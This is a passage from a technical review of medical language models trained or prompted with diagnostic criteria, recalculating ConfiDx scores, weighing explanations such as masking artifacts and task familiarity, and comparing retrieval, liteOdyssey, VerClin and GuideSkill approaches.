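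The test favoured DxDirector, which was built for this way of working, and MedFound may do better when given a finished record. Neither source compares MedFound's performance on rare diseases before and after its diagnostic training, so it is unclear how much training on common diseases contributed to its 24% on rare ones. The results also measure diagnostic accuracy, and a model can reach a correct diagnosis without checking any criteria.

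### How much of the gain survived

The tests differ too much to summarize transfer with a single number. In this table, "gain" means improvement over the untrained model unless otherwise stated.

| Test | What was new | What the model was given | How much of the gain survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfiDx, Minnesota notes | the hospital | a note and an instruction | for diagnosis, a gain of 0.162 to 0.186; the gap between incomplete and complete notes flagged was 25 points, compared with 34 to 46 in Boston |
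| ConfiDx, six diseases | the diseases | a note and an instruction | at most about two-thirds for diagnosis; the gap between incomplete and complete notes flagged fell to 5 points |
| Radiology models with reasoning rewards | four conditions, two of them close to trained ones | a question and summaries of the studies experts had cited | 75% to 81% of the macro F1 lead over the Baseline; no untrained 8B model for comparison |
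| MedGuideX | the guideline documents | the guideline passage and all the patient facts | 9.7 points higher than the untrained model; no matching score on trained guidelines |
| GUIDER | benchmarks outside its training domain | the patient's case | some improvement remained, and it exceeded that of supervised training |
| MedFound on RareArena | rare diseases, possibly present in training | a case to work through | unknown, as there was no score before diagnostic training |

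## What could explain the gains on unseen diseases

After training, the ConfiDx models diagnosed unseen diseases more accurately, flagged far more incomplete notes and sometimes named the missing evidence. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning taught the models to apply diagnostic criteria they had already learned in pretraining. Simpler explanations could also account for some of the gains, and the explanations predict different results on new tests.

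| Explanation | What the model learned | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of checking | to compare the note with the criteria for the suspected disease | it flags incomplete notes much more often than complete ones, whatever the disease, and changes its answer when the written rule changes |
| Readiness to answer "uncertain" | that this answer is often right | it flags complete and incomplete notes about equally |
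| Traces of masking | that notes with deleted text read differently | it flags masked notes on any disease, but misses gaps in unedited notes |
| Memory of the criteria | to recite what pretraining taught it | it does well on well-known diseases and fails when the criteria are altered or invented |
| Familiarity with the task | what kind of answer the instruction asks for | a few examples, or training with no medical content, give much of the same gain |

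Several of these explanations could be true at once. The models received only a note and an instruction, so even a model that checked the note against the criteria for an unseen disease had to recall those criteria from memory. Memory is an alternative to the explanation that the checking skill carried over only if the model recites the criteria without comparing them with the note.

### Recalculating the ConfiDx scores

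The published recall (which Zhou and colleagues call accuracy) and F1, already used to estimate the false alarms, also give the models' precision:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.497 × 0.471 / (0.942 − 0.497) = 0.53

They also give balanced accuracy, the average of the share of incomplete notes flagged and the share of complete notes left alone. On unseen diseases, the models flagged 47.1% of the incomplete notes and left 57.8% of the complete notes alone, so balanced accuracy is 0.52. A model that ignores the evidence scores 0.5, however many notes it flags.

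In the table below, recall and F1 are the published scores. The other three columns are calculated from them and do not appear in the paper.

| Test | Recall | F1 | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 from flagging as many notes at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained diseases, Boston | 0.594 to 0.658 | 0.644 to 0.709 | 0.70 to 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Trained diseases, Minnesota | 0.497 | 0.569 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
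| Unseen diseases, Boston | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Unseen diseases, before training | 0.046 | 0.083 | about 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Training raised the F1 score on unseen diseases from 0.083 to 0.497. Flagging the same number of notes at random would have raised it to 0.47, so more than 90% of the increase could come from flagging more notes. Balanced accuracy rose only from about 0.49 to 0.52.

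Averages over four models could hide some ability. They would hide little if the four had similar recall, as they did on the trained diseases, but if recall ranged from 0.30 to 0.63, the same averages would be consistent with a balanced accuracy of about 0.54. One model could also have done better than the rest, reaching about 0.60 if the other three were at chance. A confusion table, which counts the right and wrong answers for each kind of note, would show whether the averages hide any ability, but the main paper does not include one.

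Sampling error adds further uncertainty. For one model tested on 409 notes, the 95% margin of error for balanced accuracy is about ±0.05, so a score of 0.52 could reflect no ability or a modest ability of 0.57. The Minnesota result of 0.62 is more certain. With a margin of about ±0.03, it is well above chance.

The paper's confidence intervals for the unseen diseases, like those for the trained ones, are much narrower than they should be for the number of notes tested. The lowest diagnostic accuracy on unseen diseases was 0.263, with a reported interval of 0.257 to 0.270. The standard binomial calculation for 409 notes gives 0.22 to 0.31, and getting an interval as narrow as the published one would take more than 17,000 notes. Zhou and colleagues used a bootstrap, which redraws a test set of the same size at random 200 times and recalculates the score each time. This method should give intervals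 about three and a half times as wide for 409 notes as for 4,874, but the published intervals are about equally wide for both. They are therefore a poor guide to how much the results on unseen diseases could vary by chance.

### Answering "uncertain" more often

Half of the training notes were labeled "insufficient information," which encouraged the models to use that label freely. Under cross-entropy loss, a model that cannot judge a note minimizes its expected loss by giving the label a probability of one half, its frequency in training. The trained models applied the label to about 45% of all the notes on unseen diseases.

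The same thing happens outside medicine. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of whether models decline questions they lack the information to answer, tested models fine-tuned to abstain. The training raised the share of unanswerable questions that a 3-billion-parameter model correctly declined from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, while every configuration without this kind of training attempted at least 78.7%. It could have answered many of the questions it declined, since its base model answered 43.2% of them correctly. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. *DeclineCraft* concludes that the training moved models along the trade-off between caution and helpfulness without improving the trade-off.

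Abstention also transfers poorly between subjects. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), models that learned to abstain on questions about when events happened also correctly abstained more often on other kinds of question. The gain was partial, and the paper concludes that the ability is hard to generalise.

Making a model readier to report missing information can still be useful if it detects gaps but doesn't report them. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that identify a question as under-specified in their reasoning, then answer it anyway. Leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both detection and abstention, but models still abstained less often than they detected the problem. If the untrained ConfiDx models had also detected missing information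 without reporting it, making them readier to report it should have helped separate incomplete notes from complete ones, but it barely did so on unseen diseases.

Researchers could test whether training teaches a model to recognize incomplete notes by recording the probability it gives to "insufficient information" for each note, before and after training. If only the trained model gives that answer a higher probability on incomplete notes than on complete ones, it learned the distinction in training. If the untrained model already does, training has mostly lowered the threshold for giving the answer.

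### Traces left by masking

In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a program can exploit the clues left by deleting or altering text. They used questions that require facts from several passages, and made incomplete versions by removing passages or changing a name that linked two of them.

A simple classifier used only surface features such as length and shared words. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks the complete version of a pair above the incomplete one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

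| How the researchers broke the evidence | AUC from surface features |
|---|---|
| Removed all supporting passages | 0.959 |
| Removed one supporting passage | 0.922 |
| Changed the linking name in one passage | 0.568 |

Deletion, the method closest to masking, was the easiest to detect. When a name was changed, the classifier could not detect the problem, but a language model could. On another set of questions, a program reached an AUC of 0.997 by measuring how natural each passage sounded, without connecting the passages.

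Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, found that fine-tuning on crude gaps can destroy an ability the model already had. They asked Qwen2.5-7B whether evidence supported a scientific claim, refuted it or was not enough to decide. The test that matters most here had 54 cases where people had confirmed that the evidence was relevant but insufficient.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | F1 on empty evidence | Share of the 54 hard cases recognised |
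|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.963 |
| Empty evidence only | 1.000 | 0.011 |
| Five kinds of insufficient evidence | 0.955 | 0.856 |

A model trained on blank evidence spotted every blank but missed almost everything else. Training on a mixture avoided most of this problem. The untrained model's 0.963 also makes it look better than it was, because it answered "not enough information" for 45.3% of all cases when the correct share was 34.5%. After mixed training, the model missed a few more hard cases but gave that answer 34.3% of the time, close to the correct share.

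These studies make it plausible that masking helped ConfiDx on the trained diseases, but they explain less about the unseen ones. The unseen-disease notes came from the same hospital, and the researchers masked them in the same way, so a model that had learned general signs of deletion should have kept its advantage on them. Instead, ConfiDx's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance. If ConfiDx relied on traces of the masking, those traces were probably specific to each disease, such as the absence of a phrase that notes about acute liver failure usually contain.

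Han and colleagues also designed a control to separate checking the evidence from detecting edits. Alongside the original and the broken version, they made a third version in which they changed the linking name to the same new name in both passages, so the evidence still connected. A model that follows the evidence should treat this version like the original. In a follow-up on 2,276 new pairs, five of the six trained systems reacted more to the edit than to the broken link.

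A clinical version could delete a fasting glucose of 140 mg/dL from two diabetes records. The first record also has A1C results of 7.0% and 6.8%, so two abnormal results remain and the diagnosis still holds. The second has only the A1C of 7.0% besides the glucose, so the deletion leaves the diagnosis unconfirmed. A model that detects deletions would flag both records, while one that checks the criteria would flag only the second.

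### Naming the missing criterion

The best evidence for a habit of checking is that the trained models could sometimes name what was missing. On unseen diseases, they gave between 14.2% and 18.7% of the correct explanations. They could not have learned these from other notes about the same disease, as the model could have in the liver case, because they had seen no notes about the unseen diseases.

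How much could a model score by guessing? Suppose it flags a note, takes its own diagnosis as correct and then lists some of the criteria for that disease without looking at the note. Its expected score is:

share of incomplete notes flagged × share with the right disease × share of that disease's criteria listed

The models flagged 47% of the incomplete notes and diagnosed about 28% of all notes correctly. Notes on the unseen diseases contained an average of 3.71 pieces of supporting evidence, used here as a rough count of the criteria.

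| Strategy after flagging a note | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Name one criterion at random for the model's own diagnosis | 0.04 |
| Name one at random, if the model always knew the disease | 0.13 |
| List every criterion for the model's own diagnosis | 0.13 |
| Reported for the trained models | 0.142 to 0.187 |

These estimates assume that the models flagged notes equally often whether or not their diagnosis was right, and that criteria for the wrong disease never match. Both assumptions probably make guessing look a little worse than it is, because diseases in one specialty share symptoms and tests.

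The models clearly did better than they would have by naming one criterion blindly, so they must have had some information about the criteria for diseases they had never trained on. This supports the memory explanation. They were only slightly ahead of a model that lists every criterion, because the score doesn't penalize naming evidence that is present. If each incomplete note lacked one item, the margin of error around the best score of 0.187 reaches down to about 0.13.

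The models' false alarms would be more revealing. When a model flagged a complete note, it presumably named something as missing, and a reviewer could look for that item in the note. If the named items were usually there, the model was listing criteria without checking the note for them. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the named items were present.

### Familiarity with the task

A model can fail a test because it hasn't learned what kind of answer the test requires, which may be why LLaMA named the acidosis in the liver case and not its cause. Thousands of examples would teach any model what kind of answer to give, and that lesson should apply to new diseases too.

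Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to measure this effect by letting every model practise before the test. Their method has two stages:

1. The model practises with reinforcement learning on a single labelled example, which shows it the format and the kind of answer expected.
2. The model writes 32 answers to each test question. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the answers that match it. No one supplies the true answer.

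If 20 of the model's 32 answers to a patient's case are appendicitis and 12 are cholecystitis, the program rewards the appendicitis answers, even if they are wrong. This can only make the model more consistent and better at a task it could already partly do, not teach it new medical facts.

In mathematics, models fine-tuned for reasoning scored on average 27 points higher than their base model in the original comparison. After every model had practised, the difference almost disappeared. However, one model that had learned from the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead.

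Wang and Heckel also tested diagnosis on the four abdominal diseases from the emergency records that Hager and colleagues assembled. The prompt contained the diagnostic criteria and all the patient information. Here the first stage used four labelled cases, one for each disease.

| Model | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 21.9% | 42.3% |
| MedGemma-3-4B | 69.4% | 86% |

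Guessing at random among the four diseases would score 25%, so the smallest model started below chance. The program required an exact match with a disease name written inside a box, so some of the early failures may have been formatting errors. After practice, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did about as well as the doctors in the original study.

For comparison, the 9-billion-parameter model that Shen and colleagues trained on about 10,000 guideline questions improved from 81.6% to 85.2% on the same benchmark. The prompts and scoring differed, so four labelled cases may not be as good as guideline training, but the comparison shows that a gain of a few points on this benchmark is weak evidence of a new skill.

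The practice stage has its own risks. When Wang and Heckel skipped the labelled cases, a small Qwen model answered appendicitis 99.93% of the time. It earned nearly full rewards because its answers almost always agreed with one another, but its accuracy was 25.0%.

The study is limited evidence about whether the model follows criteria. The patients all had one of four diseases, and the model had to choose one, so it never had to recognise that the evidence was insufficient. None of the diseases was new to the model after the first stage. In the second stage, the model also practised on the test questions themselves. Wang and Heckel checked that the gains in mathematics held on questions the model had not practised on, but they do not report this check for the medical cases. Some of the gain may also come from more consistent answers. A model that gives the right answer in 20 of 32 attempts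 scores 62.5% on that patient, and it would score 100% if it learned always to give its most common answer.

Familiarity with the task could account for much of ConfiDx's 6 to 9 percentage point improvement in diagnosing unseen diseases. The gain on trained diseases was at least 13 points. Familiarity with the task should help about equally with both, so the larger gain probably includes some learning about the particular diseases. Researchers could test the familiarity explanation directly by giving the untrained models a few solved notes as examples, or some practice as Wang and Heckel did, before comparing them with the trained models.

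### Training on format alone

A stricter test would be to train a second model on the same notes and layout as ConfiDx, but with the "sufficient" and "insufficient" labels shuffled among the notes. This model would learn how to answer and how often to use each label, but not how to judge the evidence. If it still scored an F1 near 0.47 on unseen diseases, training on the correct labels would have added little there.

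In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), an experiment of this kind in mathematics, a model rewarded only for correct formatting improved about as much as one rewarded for correct answers over the first 15 training steps. Format accounted for about 85% of the improvement in that phase. The model rewarded for formatting then stopped improving, even after 100 steps, while the other kept improving.

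Even random rewards can improve a model's scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, describes a Qwen mathematics model that gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from true ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer test. One proposed reason is that Qwen had already seen the older test. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Other researchers point to how the training algorithm limits its updates, or to the strength of the model, and the review leaves the question open.

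Gains from training also depend on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment with two versions of one OLMo model, taken from different points in its original training. Both learned from the same answers and the same random rewards, but they improved by different amounts. The difference must have come from what each version could already do.

This bears on MedGuideX, because Shen and colleagues trained only Qwen models. Reinforcement learning on guideline questions added 6.2 points on published cases, but without a run with random or format-only rewards, it is unclear how many of those points came from the guidelines. Their test with new guidelines has its own weaknesses, but its result is harder to explain this way, because practice with the format alone would not teach a model which changes to a patient mattered.

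### Changing the rule

The most decisive control is to keep the same patient and change the criteria. For example, the patient could have A1C results of 7.0% and 6.8%.

| Criteria in the prompt | Answer under the written rule | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: A1C of 6.5% or more, twice | established | established |
| Diabetes: A1C of 7.5% or more, twice | not established | established |
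| None | no written rule to apply | established |
| An invented disease: A1C between 6.6% and 7.1%, twice | established | nothing to remember |

A model with a general bias toward answering "uncertain" would give that answer about equally often in every row. Only a model that applies the written rule would get the first, second and fourth rows right.

No study of a model fine-tuned on diagnostic criteria appears to have run this test. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) come close in another field. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, they trained a small model to choose actions under company policies, using pairs of situations in which one changed fact reversed the right action. On new policies built from templates, the model got both situations right in 98.7% of pairs, up from 30%. But they decline to call this rule-following, because the model might have learned the pattern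 of the templates. They say the missing test would change only the rule, with extra runs that delete the rule or replace it with the wrong one.

Their results on real policies support that caution. On 36 short insurance, policy and contract questions written by people, the model scored 50% both before and after training. On 29 harder ones, its score rose from 41% to 48%, a difference of two questions. Near-perfect scores on generated rules therefore did not carry over to rules written by people. The same could happen to a medical model trained on generated guideline questions, though MedGuideX also improved on published cases.

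Most medical studies change the patient instead of the rule. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on questions about whether a drug was safe. The models averaged 63.6% on questions that followed the guideline directly and 45.1% when a changed detail about the patient altered which rule applied. Every model did worse on the altered questions, including the medical models, though these did better than the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on the altered questions, solved only 48.3% of the linked pairs. Results like these show that a model can apply a rule correctly but fail to detect when it stops applying. However, because the rules themselves stay the same, a model could in principle pass this test from memory.

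Testing models on invented content rules out knowledge from pretraining as an explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) introduces MedCounterFact, a set of medical questions in which researchers replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the trial evidence, with something else. Some replacements were made-up words, which the model could not have learned about in pretraining, and others were toxic substances. The benchmark concerns treatments, but researchers could invent diseases in the same way.

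Invented diseases also avoid a problem with altered criteria, because they have no correct threshold outside the prompt. If a prompt gives 7.5% as the diabetes threshold, a model that rejects that figure may be protecting the patient from a misprint, and marking its answer wrong would penalise useful knowledge.

### Notes that were already incomplete

The remaining control replaces masked notes with notes that nobody has edited. One source is recorded consultations, which have both a transcript of what the patient said and the doctor's note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared notes with transcripts in two public collections. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. The 53 notes in the first collection averaged 10.7 such differences each, and the 45 in the second averaged 7.1. In the first collection, 56% of all differences, including minor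 ones, were missing facts.

Researchers could pick the notes in which a missing fact bears on a diagnostic criterion. The model would read only the note, and researchers would use the transcript to check whether the patient met the criterion. Some cases would be missing a fact that would have ruled the disease out, which masking cannot produce. However, there are fewer than 100 of these notes, and many of their omissions are reasonable because a good note is shorter than the conversation.

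Du and colleagues collected 1,200 documents that offer more cases. Each expression of certainty or doubt is graded on five levels, so researchers could select notes whose writers were unsure. But a model could then answer "uncertain" just by spotting words such as "possible", and deleting those words would bring back the problem of edited text. Researchers could instead pair similarly worded notes, one that meets the criteria and one that doesn't, and have clinicians judge every criterion from the unedited record.

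## Supplying the criteria at run time

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and supply, with each case, the text of the criteria, a written procedure for reaching a diagnosis, or rules that an ordinary program runs. Covering a new disease then requires a new document but no labelled patient notes. However, even the most accurate model in the MEGA-CDP tests got about a quarter of its decisions wrong with the guideline in the prompt, so several groups have tried to control how the model uses what it receives.

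### Retrieving guideline text

The simplest method is retrieval-augmented generation. A search program compares the case with a library of guideline passages and adds the closest matches to the prompt.

Supplying criteria at run time has helped little on diagnostic benchmarks. Shen and colleagues found that retrieval raised Qwen3.5-9B's average by 0.8 points, while MedGuideX training raised it by 5.6. Cao, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave four models the five closest guideline recommendations for each case in *GuideSkill*. Average accuracy rose by 0.6 points for GPT-5.4 but fell by 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 2.4 for both MedGemma-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.552 for a system with guideline retrieval and 0.556 for GPT-5.2. The retrieval system was much worse at following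 instructions (0.35 against 0.52).

One likely reason is that the search has to find the right criteria before anyone has settled on a suspected disease. Abdominal pain, for example, matches passages about dozens of diseases, and the wrong passages can distract the model.

### How clinicians revised liteOdyssey's procedure

*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes liteOdyssey, which gives an unchanged language model a long written procedure and access to five public sources of medical knowledge. The model receives a patient's clinical features and returns five ranked diseases, each with the gene involved, the evidence and a confidence level.

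The procedure began as a description of how an expert works. The researchers improved it by repeating a cycle on the same 50 cases, which covered 43 diseases:

1. GPT-5.4 diagnosed the cases using the current procedure, without seeing the answers.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each run against a scheme that experts had designed, traced failures to a particular phase or rule, and proposed changes.
3. A clinician accepted a change only if it was sound medicine, and only if results on the 50 cases did not get worse.

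The researchers stopped after 42 rounds, 17 of which had led to changes, because results had levelled off. The cycle resembles reinforcement learning, but it rewrites a document instead of updating the model's parameters.

The final procedure has eight phases. The model forms a first impression from the most specific features, searches for genes linked to them, and checks how well established each gene's link to disease is. It then compares candidate diseases with the patient, rates its confidence, searches again for anything unexplained, re-examines the leading candidate against its rivals, and writes the ranking.

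In one case, a patient had thickened skull bones, short fingers, stiff joints and hearing loss. GPT-5.4 alone ranked Lenz-Majewski hyperostotic dwarfism first and did not reach the right answer. With the procedure, the model searched a database that links features to genes, found that *SMAD4* matched 11 of the patient's features, and looked up the diseases that gene causes. After 29 tool calls, it correctly ranked Myhre syndrome first. The procedure can also lead to a wrong answer. In a case of Nijmegen breakage syndrome, GPT-5.4 alone was right, but liteOdyssey found a very similar disease in the literature and chose it instead.

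The procedure gives general rules for weighing evidence rather than criteria for each disease. For example, if two candidates belong to different gene families and one has more than twice the other's search score, the model should keep the higher-scoring one ahead, whatever its general impression. Within a family, it should choose the disease that best fits the whole patient. An absent feature counts for less than a present one, because the description may be incomplete. The procedure includes a few diseases as examples, but otherwise the model gets the facts about each disease from the databases or its own memory. liteOdyssey therefore tests whether a general method of diagnosis carries over to new diseases, which is a different skill from deciding whether a patient meets a particular set of written criteria.

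### liteOdyssey's results

This table shows how often the correct disease came first. The comparison model had neither the procedure nor the tools.

| Patients | Model alone | liteOdyssey |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,243 public cases (722 diseases) | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| The 679 diseases outside development | 25.9% | 59.0% |
| 150 public cases of recently described or poorly indexed diseases | 10.7% | 60.7% |
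| 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network | 16.7% | 20.4% |
| The 465 network patients outside development | 15.5% | 19.1% |

The gain was almost the same on diseases outside the 43 used in development, so it did not come only from tips about those diseases. The procedure also worked unchanged with other models. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the correct disease first in 57.6% of cases on LIRICAL, the benchmark that supplied the development cases, close to GPT-5.4's 58.6%. Qwen3.6-35B, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, reached 57.2% on the other public benchmark, PhenoPacket Store, but only 40.3% on LIRICAL. It sometimes got stuck in a loop and failed to finish.

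Much of the improvement came from the databases. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 increasing amounts of help, using a slightly stricter scoring method.

| Help given | LIRICAL (370 cases) | PhenoPacket, poorly indexed diseases (150) | PhenoPacket, other cases (573) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| A prompt that GPT-5.5 had optimised | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| The same prompt and access to the databases | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
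| The full procedure and purpose-built tools | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

Across all 1,093 cases, full liteOdyssey got about 427 more right than the model alone, and about 130 (30%) of these came from the last step. That step combines the written procedure with better search tools, so 30% is an upper limit on what the procedure added to database access. Its contribution was largest for poorly indexed diseases, where a simple search is most likely to miss the answer.

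Database access may also have made the public cases easier than real ones. PhenoPacket Store takes its cases from published reports, and PubMed is one of liteOdyssey's sources, so a search could find the report a test case came from.

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network offers a harder test, because a standard investigation had failed to diagnose its patients before the network's specialists did. Nguyen and colleagues first extended the procedure using 50 of these patients, and ran it with GPT-5.3. Among the 465 patients not used in development, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first for 89 and the model alone for 72, a gain of only 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.8). Physicians who did not know which system had produced each answer judged that liteOdyssey had found the exact diagnosis for 31.8% of patients, compared with 26.6% for the model alone. The researchers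 ran the step-by-step comparison only on public cases, so the procedure's share of this smaller gain is unknown.

### Rules with four truth values

In VerClin, the system described in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, a language model translates guideline passages into specific rules, made of conditions joined by ALL, ANY and NOT, and splits the patient's case into separate claims. A conventional program then compares the claims with the rules and labels each condition "entailed" (met), "contradicted" (unmet), "unknown" (undocumented) or "both". "Both" means the evidence conflicts, as when a letter lists cirrhosis but a later note records its absence.

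The program combines the values as follows:

- NOT swaps entailed and contradicted, and leaves unknown and both as they are.
- ALL is contradicted if any condition is contradicted. Otherwise it is both if any condition is both, entailed if every condition is entailed, and unknown in all other cases.
- ANY is entailed if any option is entailed. Otherwise it is both if any option is both, contradicted if every option is contradicted, and unknown in all other cases.

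The acute liver failure case from the ConfiDx data can illustrate this. In VerClin's notation, a simplified rule would be:

ALL (brain swelling, raised INR, symptoms for under seven weeks, NOT cirrhosis)

The note supports the first three conditions, so they are entailed. It doesn't mention cirrhosis, so "cirrhosis" is unknown, and therefore so are "NOT cirrhosis" and the whole rule. VerClin would then prompt a language model to look for anything else in the case that settles whether the patient has cirrhosis. If there is nothing, the rule stays unresolved, which is correct under the criteria.

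However, the result depends on how the developer writes the rule. VerClin also has hard exclusions, which are separate from the main rule and block it, but the program ignores an exclusion whose value is unknown. The table shows the outcome for the same patient when cirrhosis is a condition inside the rule and when it is a hard exclusion.

| What the record contains about cirrhosis | Value of the rule with NOT cirrhosis inside it | Result with cirrhosis as a hard exclusion |
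|---|---|---|
| A denial | entailed | matched |
| Nothing | unknown | matched |
| A confirmed history | contradicted | excluded |
| Conflicting statements | both | unresolved |

In the second row, the hard exclusion effectively treats an undocumented finding as absent. This suits VerClin's purpose, to bring up guidance that a doctor should consider. Its developers give the example of a man with chest tightness and a normal first heart test who has recently taken a 13-hour flight and has a sore calf. A model that relies on likelihood might recommend sending him home, while VerClin is meant to still show the doctor the guidance on blood clots. A program that establishes diagnoses would need the stricter form of the rule.

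After matching, language models acting as specialists drop guidance that doesn't apply to the patient, and GPT-5.2 writes the answer. Nothing checks that the answer follows the matched rules. These are the scores on three sets of general medical questions, which are not tests of diagnostic criteria:

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med (reasoning and safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
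| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.4 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieval | 45.7 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
| VerClin | 50.4 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

VerClin's lead over GPT-5.2 alone is misleading because its catalogue of rules came from the benchmarks' guideline and grading material. The developers state that they left out the test data, but in their analysis they separate "case-authored" guidance from guidance written for other cases, which suggests that some rules came from the cases under test. They also corrected the rules using failures on the same benchmarks, and describe the results as fitted performance, not generalisation to new material. The comparison with retrieval is fairer because both systems used the same catalogue. In that comparison, the whole VerClin process added between 0 and 5 points.

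Retrieval also produced a large gain on HealthBench Professional but had only small effects on diagnosis. It seems to work much better when the library contains passages close to the expected answer.

### GuideSkill's diagnostic functions

Cao and colleagues built a library of rules from independent guidelines. They kept 3,938 guidelines from the public collection that MedGuideX also used, and extracted 1,200 recommendations for confirming or ruling out a disease. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these recommendations into 349 Python functions, called skills, one for each disease category in the ICD-10 coding system. Each skill rates the evidence for its disease as 0 (not supported), 1 (compatible), 2 (strongly suggestive) or 3 (confirmed).

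This first library, GuideSkill-Zero, covered the correct diagnosis in only 56.5% of the test cases. The researchers then had Claude explain the diagnoses in 13,052 labelled cases and turn recurring patterns into rules. The resulting library, GuideSkill-Evo, has 473 skills and covers 99.5% of the test cases. But 267 of those skills, more than half, come from cases alone and don't represent criteria from a guideline.

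To diagnose a patient, the language model lists five candidates and extracts the findings that each candidate's skill needs. The final score is:

score = α × 1/(position in the model's list) + (1 − α) × (skill rating)/3

The default α of 0.5 gives both parts equal weight. In a published example, a 60-year-old woman has stomach ulcers, and a biopsy shows non-caseating granulomas, which are clusters of immune cells without dead tissue at the centre. The correct diagnosis is sarcoidosis.

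| Candidate | Position | Skill rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease | 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Sarcoidosis | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Stomach cancer | 3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Tuberculosis | 4 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Gastric ulcer | 5 | 1 | 0.27 |

Cao and colleagues report that the skills moved sarcoidosis into first place. But under their formula, Crohn's disease would stay first unless α was below 0.4 (our calculation), so either the example used a different setting or it contains an error.

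The sarcoidosis rating also depends on how the system treats missing evidence. The skill gives a 3 for these granulomas only if other causes have been excluded. The researchers explain the rating by saying that the record doesn't support other causes, which is a weaker condition than excluding them. The tuberculosis skill rated the same case as compatible with tuberculosis. Under strict criteria, sarcoidosis would be likely but not established.

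GuideSkill-Evo raised average accuracy over direct prompting for all four models, including from 47.7% to 57.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 43.4% to 51.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. When Claude read the same rules as plain text and assigned the ratings itself, accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 60.9% for the functions on the same 349 cases. The benefit therefore did not depend on running code, and seems to come from comparing each candidate diagnosis with its own criteria, which ordinary retrieval doesn't make the model do. The code did add consistency, giving identical results in all five runs.

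One clinician reviewed ten skills. About 95% of the initial rules in the guideline-based skills agreed with their sources, and nine of the ten final skills needed no more than minor edits. In 51 new cases, the skills' ratings matched the clinician's exactly in only 43% and were within one level in 86%, but one level can be the difference between a likely diagnosis and a confirmed one.

### A direct comparison with training

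Cao and colleagues also came closest to a fair comparison by training Qwen3.5-9B on the same guidelines and cases they used to build the skills. Their average gives four benchmarks equal weight, although the smallest has 55 cases and the largest 894. The last column, calculated from their percentages, weights every case equally.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct out of 1,403 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 43.4% | 417 |
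| Guideline retrieval | 41.0% | 366 |
| Fine-tuning on guidelines | 44.5% | 467 |
| GuideSkill-Zero (guidelines only) | 46.4% | 465 |
| Fine-tuning on cases | 45.2% | 474 |
| Reinforcement learning on cases | 44.3% | 481 |
| Fine-tuning on guidelines, then reinforcement learning on cases | 45.9% | 478 |
| GuideSkill-Evo (guidelines and cases) | 51.0% | 511 |

GuideSkill-Evo leads the best trained model by 5.1 points when averaged across benchmarks, but by only 2.1 points when every case counts equally. Most of the 5.1-point lead comes from the smallest benchmark, where GuideSkill-Evo got 19 of 55 cases right and the best trained model got 12. When both methods used only guidelines, they performed about equally, with 465 and 467 correct cases.

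The trained models also had some disadvantages. They learned from the cases' final diagnoses, while GuideSkill-Evo had a much stronger model explain each case and write the rules. Judging by the reported settings, fine-tuning on cases updated the parameters only about 60 times. Cao and colleagues did not include MedGuideX in the comparison, although the two projects share several authors and a base model. MedGuideX's published scores aren't comparable with GuideSkill's, because MedGuideX's benchmarks accepted equivalent names for a disease and GuideSkill's required the right code. With Claude, 61% of GuideSkill-Evo's errors arose because the right code was not among the five candidates, and in three-quarters of those the model had listed a related diagnosis under another code.

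Other comparisons are less evenly matched. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on Brazil's official guidelines beat Google's AI Overview by 13.4 and 8.1 points on two tests. AI Overview uses a different model and searches the open web, so the result doesn't show how well an untrained 14-billion-parameter model would do if given the same guidelines at run time. Staniek and colleagues did give their untrained models the written rule, but those models had far less practice than the trained one.

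### Cost, inspection and privacy

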